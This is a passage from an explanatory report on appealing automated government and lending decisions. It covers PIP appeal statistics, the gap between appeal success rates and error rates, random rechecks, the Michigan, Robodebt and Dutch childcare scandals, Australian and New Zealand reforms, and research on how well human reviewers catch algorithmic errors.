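| Internal reconsideration | The facts, and the condition or reason that counted against her | Mistakes in the organisation's own policy |
| Fresh review | The criteria, and how to ask for the review | Mistakes that people and the AI both make |
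| Independent tribunal | The facts, rule, evidence, reasoning and deadline | Everyone who does not appeal |
| Random recheck | Nothing, but the checker needs the file and a record of the decision | Most individual mistakes, unless they share a cause |

### Who appeals and who wins

The best figures come from Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British benefit for people with long-term disabilities. Officials decide these claims after a health assessment, so the figures measure how appeals work rather than the accuracy of AI. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions made in England and Wales between 2021 and 2025. Claimants could dispute a refusal or an award they thought too low.

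| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Asked the department to reconsider | 20% of decisions |
| Reconsideration changed the award | 16% of those completed |
| Appealed to the tribunal | 7% of decisions |
| Department gave way before the hearing | 19% of appeals |
| Claimant won at the hearing | 65% of hearings |
| Tribunal overturned the decision | 3% of decisions |

Claimants cannot go to the tribunal until the department has reconsidered its decision. Of every 100 who complete that step, 84 get no change but only 34 appeal, so at least 50 are refused again and do not appeal. Some of them presumably accept the decision. Others may be too ill or tired to continue, or may take a second refusal as proof that they were wrong.

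Claimants won 60 per cent of British social security appeal hearings held between April and June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The rate was 67 per cent for Personal Independence Payment and 45 per cent for Universal Credit. The average case took 37 weeks.

American disability claims show a similar gap between internal and independent review. In recent years officials have approved roughly 15 per cent of the claims they reconsidered, while judges have approved about half of those that reached a hearing. The Social Security Administration tried removing the reconsideration step in ten states from 1999 to 2020, according to its *SSI Annual Statistical Report, 2025*. If reconsideration seldom changes anything, removing it gets people to a judge sooner. But it also sends judges simple mistakes that an official could have fixed.

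Credit has no comparable system. American borrowers can dispute errors in their credit files but have no general right to make a lender reconsider. From 2011 Britain's largest banks let small businesses appeal against refusals under a voluntary scheme with an outside monitor. Nearly 40 per cent of appeals succeeded in the first year. The banks still chose whom to lend to, so a review can change many decisions even when it is voluntary.

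Research funders generally allow appeals only about procedure. The US National Institutes of Health will consider a complaint that a reviewer was biased, had a conflict of interest or made a factual mistake, but not that the reviewer's scientific opinion was wrong. The European Commission sets similar limits. Few funders publish how often such appeals succeed. These limits make sense if experts have read the proposal and disagreed about it. They make less sense when only a model has evaluated it, because the applicant is then asking for a first expert opinion.

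### Why the success rate is not the error rate

A funder can't infer from the tribunal figures that officials get 60 per cent of decisions wrong, or from the 3 per cent overturned that the system is 97 per cent accurate. An invented case shows why.

Suppose a system rejects 10,000 applications and 1,000 of these rejections are wrong. One applicant in ten appeals, whether or not the rejection was right, so the appeals cover 100 wrong rejections and 900 correct ones. The appeal body reverses 80 of the 100 wrong rejections and none of the correct ones, which leaves 920 people wrongly rejected.

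Now suppose that most people who were correctly refused realise it, and only 25 of them appeal. Nothing else changes.

| Who appeals | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Wrong rejections left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrongly refused, 900 correctly refused | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 920 |
| 100 wrongly refused, 25 correctly refused | 125 | 80 | 64% | 920 |

The system is equally bad in both versions. The success rate rises from 8 to 64 per cent only because fewer people bring hopeless appeals.

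In the PIP statistics, for example, claimants win 80 per cent of hearings about the department's reviews of existing awards, compared with 65 per cent for initial decisions. Yet tribunals overturn only 1 per cent of all reviews, compared with 3 per cent of all initial decisions. Reviews look worse by the first measure but better by the second, because 93 per cent of the people reviewed kept an award and so far fewer had anything to appeal about.

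Tribunals also see evidence that the first decision-maker did not. The directions quoted in *KE (by DE) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a case about an autistic child's disability benefit, let a tribunal consider later evidence if it relates to the time of the original decision. A new medical report can therefore win an appeal even though the official judged the original file sensibly. The refusal was still wrong, because the claimant should have had the money. Better software would not have prevented this error, though asking the claimant for the report might have.

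### Checking rejections nobody appealed

To estimate the error rate, the funder has to look at people who did not select themselves. In the invented case, 9,000 people did not appeal. The funder could draw 500 of them at random and have skilled staff decide each application again, preferably without seeing the first result. They should find about 50 mistakes, or 10 per cent. The usual margin of error is:

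> 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 500) = 0.026

The estimated rate of wrong rejections is therefore 10 per cent, give or take 2.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a rate of 5 per cent. The funder can also pay the 50 people straight away.

The 500 checks led to 50 corrections, and the 1,000 appeals led to 80. The checks reach people who did not know they had a case or could not face arguing it, and they can also expose a common cause. If 30 of the 50 mistakes came from software that missed Pension Credit, the same fault probably affected about 540 of the 9,000. The council could then search its records for all the affected cases and correct them without waiting for letters.

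The checkers can be wrong too. If they miss one mistake in five, they will find 40 of 50 and report an error rate of 8 per cent instead of 10. Having two people check each file separately would reduce this problem for a benefit with clear conditions. Loan rejections are harder to check, because nobody knows whether the borrower would have repaid. A bank could lend to a small random group of people just below its cut-off and see whether they repay, though it would lose some money. For grants, the recheck can show whether experts would have kept a proposal that the AI removed, but experts disagree so much that the funder would need several opinions on each proposal.

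### Michigan, Robodebt and the Dutch parents

Three scandals show what can happen when an organisation gives people poor notice and relies on them to appeal. Most of the victims had already claimed benefits and faced accusations or debts, rather than refusals of new applications. They had money to lose, which should have made them more likely to appeal than someone who had never received any.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the program could send a questionnaire, treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud and impose a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped using once they found work. Some claimants learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the appeal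 deadline had passed.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93 per cent involved no fraud. At that rate, a random check of 50 files would have found around 46 false accusations, probably within weeks. The agency also reviewed about 31,000 cases in which a person had played some part, and about 44 per cent of those were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but human involvement was not enough to make the accusations reliable.

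Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over fortnights. It raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). At its height it produced 20,000 debts a week, about as many as staff had previously produced in a year. An independent tribunal could cancel a debt free of charge, but only about one in 2,000 mistaken decisions reached it.

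Even successful appeals cancelled only the winner's own debt, while the software kept billing other people. Carney describes how the government declined to challenge its defeats at the tribunal's first level, which kept them from becoming public. The scheme ran for more than three years before a court case ended it in 2019. The government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

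In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over small errors such as a missing signature, and demanded the whole benefit back. Its risk-scoring model used nationality as a factor. The government has recognised more than 40,000 wronged parents, up from an early estimate of 26,000. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British legal charity JUSTICE, notes that parents often did not know why their payments had stopped. The authority also refused to give them its evidence or reasoning, so they could not appeal effectively.

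Better letters would not have helped all of the parents. Until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required it to reclaim everything, even after a minor error, so parents who fully understood their case still lost there. Anyone who judged the system by its appeals would have seen a low success rate and concluded that the decisions were sound.

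Each scandal therefore called for a different remedy. Michigan needed to send notices that reached people and to stop treating those who didn't reply as guilty. Australia needed a way to correct all debts of the same kind once one person's appeal succeeded. The Dutch parents needed both reasons and a court willing to question the rule.

### New rules in Australia and New Zealand

Australia replaced its tribunal in 2024 and gave the new one a power that might have shortened Robodebt. The new tribunal's leaders can refer a problem that affects many people to ministers or department heads, and a department then has three months to report what it has done. The tribunal soon referred a case about income that officials had apparently counted in the wrong fortnights, and the department suspended recovery of the affected debts. Carney thinks this power is a considerable improvement, but points out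 that nothing guarantees a department will fix the problem. The tribunal also has to receive a suitable case. It did not detect that automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments had been unlawful since April 2022. The employment department's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025) announced money to compensate people harmed by these cancellations.

A newer dispute concerns aged care in Australia, where human assessors have, since November 2025, interviewed older people and entered the answers into a tool that sets their level of funding. The assessors cannot override it, even when someone's health has worsened and the tool assigns less support. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman, who investigates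 complaints about government, found in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. That will help people with unusual needs, but people with a common condition that the tool undervalues may not qualify, because their circumstances are not exceptional.

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government, although the Robodebt inquiry recommended one in 2023. The Attorney-General is developing a framework, and Kate Chaney MP has introduced her own *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). A government bill on disability support would let computers make decisions that call for judgement or discretion. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, says these decisions would be harder to review than human ones. Santow and Sacher (2026)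 want the bill to state which decisions are safe to automate and to provide for effective review.

People also have to know that a machine was involved. From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies that they use computers for significant decisions, but need not explain how the programs work. A general policy on a website is easy to miss. iTnews reports that in an official check of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so. In Britain, Counsel reports that campaigners had identified nine automated tools in welfare administration by September 2025 and rated six of them low on transparency.

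New Zealand passed its law in late May 2026, under urgency and without public submissions. The Ministry of Social Development may now approve software to make any decision under the provisions the law specifies. The ministry said it would not use generative AI, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). Most of the planned uses are simple. For example, the software can continue a claimant's benefit if she confirms at a yearly review that her details are unchanged, and suspend the benefit if she doesn't reply.

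The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), lists several safeguards. The ministry must give 20 working days' notice where practicable, and claimants can reply online, by telephone or by post. If the ministry cannot remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in an automated process, a person must be substantially involved. Existing appeal rights continue. The Privacy Commissioner supported stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the breadth of the power. In *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), CCS Disability Action objects that disabled people had no chance to comment before the bill became law.

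These rules are much gentler than Michigan's, since failing to reply leads to a suspension and not an accusation of fraud. But they share a weakness, because "You did not reply" can accurately explain a suspension without showing whether the claimant still qualifies. Someone who was in hospital when the notice came needs a quick way to get the payment restored, because a benefit can be cancelled after eight weeks without a response. The ministry could also phone a random sample of the people whose benefits it suspends to find out how many were still eligible.

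### What human reviewers catch

Many of these reforms rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Requiring human oversight can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a faulty system while its junior staff take the blame. Green wants agencies to show by experiment, before they use a system, that their reviewers can correct its mistakes.

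Some of the clearest figures on how often reviewers catch errors come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

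Experiments closer to funding had similar results. Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether borrowers would repay. Participants did better with a model's prediction than without it, but worse than the model alone, and they could not tell when the model was likely to be wrong. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, making lending and hiring decisions, followed a discriminatory AI about as readily as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without biased advice, they chose candidates of different races equally often, but when the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed it up to 90 per cent of the time.

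Reviewers with better information can catch a tool's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at an American child-welfare hotline after a technical fault had given them some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though they did not know about the fault. They had spoken to callers and could look up family records, so they had grounds for their own opinion. The aged-care assessors are in a similar position, so it is odd to forbid them from overriding the tool.

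Explanations do not reliably help reviewers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found that people judging an AI's route through a difficult maze relied less on wrong answers when explanations made the route much easier to check. So an official reviewing the tenant's refusal would probably benefit more from a link to the bank statement and the Pension Credit record than from a paragraph on why the software considered her ineligible.

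In most of these experiments, unlike in an appeal, nobody was objecting to the decision. A reviewer who reads "I do get Pension Credit, and here is the letter" knows where to look for a possible mistake. That is a reason to let applicants see the explanation before the reviewer does, and to have the reviewer answer each point they raise.

### Appeals written with AI

Language models can turn a refusal letter and a few documents into a decent appeal in minutes. Free tools already do this for Americans whose health insurers have refused to pay for treatment. The same help could matter a good deal to people seeking benefits, many of whom give up because the forms are long and the rules are hard to follow.

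British social security appeals rose by 55 per cent in a year, to 46,000 between April and June 2026, and 129,000 cases were waiting at the end of June. Changes in PIP decisions explain much of the rise. In the quarter to April, the department completed 42 per cent more PIP reconsiderations than a year earlier, which let more people go on to the tribunal. It also granted only 37 per cent of new PIP claims, down from 43 per cent. AI may have added to the increase, but *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* does not measure its use.

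If AI led half of the people in the invented case to appeal, instead of a tenth, the appeal body would correct 400 wrong rejections rather than 80. It would also receive 5,000 appeals rather than 1,000, and 4,500 of them would challenge correct rejections. Without more staff, everyone would wait longer, including people with good cases. Appeals written with AI can also contain made-up legal precedents or exaggerated symptoms, which waste the tribunal's time and can damage an honest claimant's credibility.

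An agency could handle some of the extra volume by separating disputes about facts from disputes about judgement. If the tenant attaches proof of her Pension Credit, an official can confirm it, rerun the rule and pay her the same day. The agency might let software do this sorting, but it should not use the model that made the original decision, because if that model misread her letter the first time, it will probably misread it again.
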